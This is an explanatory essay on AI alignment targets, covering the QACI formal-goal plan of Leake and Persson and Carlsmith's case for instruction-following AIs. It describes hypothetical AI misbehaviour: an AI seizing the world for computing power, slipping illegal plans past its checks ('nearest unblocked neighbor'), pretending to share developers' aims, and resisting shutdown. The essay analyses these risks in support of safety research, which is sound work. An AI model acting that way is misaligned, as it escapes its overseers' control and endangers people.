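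The answer has to be a mathematical function that scores each possible action between 0 and 1. The formula averages these scores over the places where the files might be, and the AI looks for an action with a high average. Leake and Persson aren't sure that averaging is best, and they also consider a bargaining rule that might make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others.

One day isn't long enough to work out what an AI should do, but the person can return an expression that contains another question, which would restart the day with their notes in the question file. They could repeat this as often as they liked.

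### Files instead of concepts

Advocates of formal goals distrust any goal that points to a concept in an AI's world-model, because the pointer may end up attached to the wrong thing or to nothing if the AI's ontology changes. They want a goal that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would pursue well, and that a real AI would therefore pursue better as it learned more.

They also think a file is easier to define than a diamond. A random file of a billion characters is the same string whatever the world is made of, and it almost certainly occurs nowhere else by chance. The formula can then use the file to refer to the person indirectly, much as speakers in 1750 referred to water without knowing its chemical composition.

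The description still relies on concepts, including simplicity, a shared past and what would have happened otherwise. Mathematicians can define these exactly, so the AI doesn't have to learn them from examples, but an exact definition can still be the wrong one. In the four-bit world, two ways of replacing the same file can lead to opposite answers. One critic thinks the AI should treat the choice between such definitions as uncertain and give weight to how people would want it to reason, but that would bring back a concept that nobody has formalised.

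The person also has to understand the question. If they have no settled idea of a good outcome, the formula can only give them more time to form one, and they may go wrong in that time. Suppose each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a useless answer, because the person has an accident or spills coffee on the keyboard. The chance of getting through 5,000 days without a useless answer is less than 1%. If three versions of the person answered each day and the AI used the majority answer, the chance of failure over all 5,000 days would fall to about 1.5%. But this assumes the three fail independently. If someone in the imagined world built a dangerous AI that took over all three computers, a majority vote wouldn't help.

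No computer could carry out the calculation, because it covers the history of every possible universe. Leake replies in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that an AI only needs to make good guesses. One of her characters points out that we can't simulate the universe from the big bang to the present, but we can guess that a certain boy is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle. An AI could also ask people.

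This seems a fair reply if the AI knows which world the formula describes. The hash example shows that it might not, and an AI that cared only about improving its guesses could be dangerous. Leake's character says that such an AI would take over the world and kill everyone, if it could, to get more computing power. Leake therefore wants the first AI isolated so that it can affect the world through only one action, which would probably be to build a better AI. Other supporters hope that an AI would be careful because it could guess that doing harm would go against its eventual goal.

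The most serious objection to QACI is that nobody knows how to make a learned optimiser adopt a goal like this. QACI offers a possible target for an AI whose goal designers can choose. Leake assumes such an AI, which accepts a mathematical expression as input and tries to find an action that scores well on it. Training by gradient descent instead rewards behaviour, and to reward the right behaviour, the trainers would need to know how well it scores on the formula. They could use their own guesses, but then the system might learn to match the guesses. Even if the system understood the formula perfectly, training would still have to make its motives point to that understanding, as in the corrigible alignment of Hubinger and colleagues.

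### Following instructions

Indirect targets are already common in everyday AI use. If a user asks a language model to format a report the way her accountant likes it, neither the developers nor the model needs to know the accountant's preferences beforehand. The developers only have to train the model to do what its instructions mean, and the details come from the user or from documents the model can read. The model can usually ask about an unforeseen case like carbon-14.

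Carlsmith argues that this kind of target tolerates errors better than a goal about the long-term future. He accepts that if a very powerful AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough, the result could be a worthless world. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions without seizing power or resisting shutdown.

As Carlsmith describes it, such an AI checks whether each action follows its instructions and rejects any that doesn't. It doesn't try to maximise the number of instructions it follows over its lifetime, just as someone who refuses to lie on principle won't tell one lie now to prevent five later. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards.

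To see why errors might matter less, suppose an AI greatly overrates 1 plan in 1,000. If it picks the highest-rated of 10,000 plans, about ten of them will be overrated, and it will probably choose one of those. If it instead takes the first plan that seems to follow its instructions, and it misjudges the same proportion of such plans, its risk of choosing a bad one is 1 in 1,000. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

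Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs will tend to maximise a consistent utility function, because otherwise they would accept series of trades that leave them worse off. A rule against lying at the present moment fits poorly with one fixed utility function. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment even if they change over time. Today it cares about not lying today, and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. He also doubts that any losses would be large enough to put much pressure on the agent to change.

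A more practical difficulty is that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. It considers 10,000 plans, of which 2,000 are illegal, and its check for illegality catches 99.9% of those, so about two get through. If breaking the law pays well, one of these may be the most profitable plan left, in which case the AI will choose it. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and accepts that it is real. An AI with a rule against lying might likewise find a way to take power without lying.

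He suggests giving long-term tasks only to the AIs that need them, since an AI could watch for suspicious behaviour or help with safety research without long-term goals. Developers can also limit what an AI can do, so that its rules need to block fewer routes to takeover. Such limits matter because, according to the traditional argument for AI risk, an AI with very many easy ways to take over would do so even if it shared our long-term goals and kept to our moral rules.

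Carlsmith grants that his argument gives no extra protection against an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. It also doesn't ensure that an AI's motives will lead to safe behaviour in situations unlike its training, and he thinks strange motives make behaviour there harder to predict. If AIs are cleverer than people and have strange motives, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to take power. If people have to do so at first, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.
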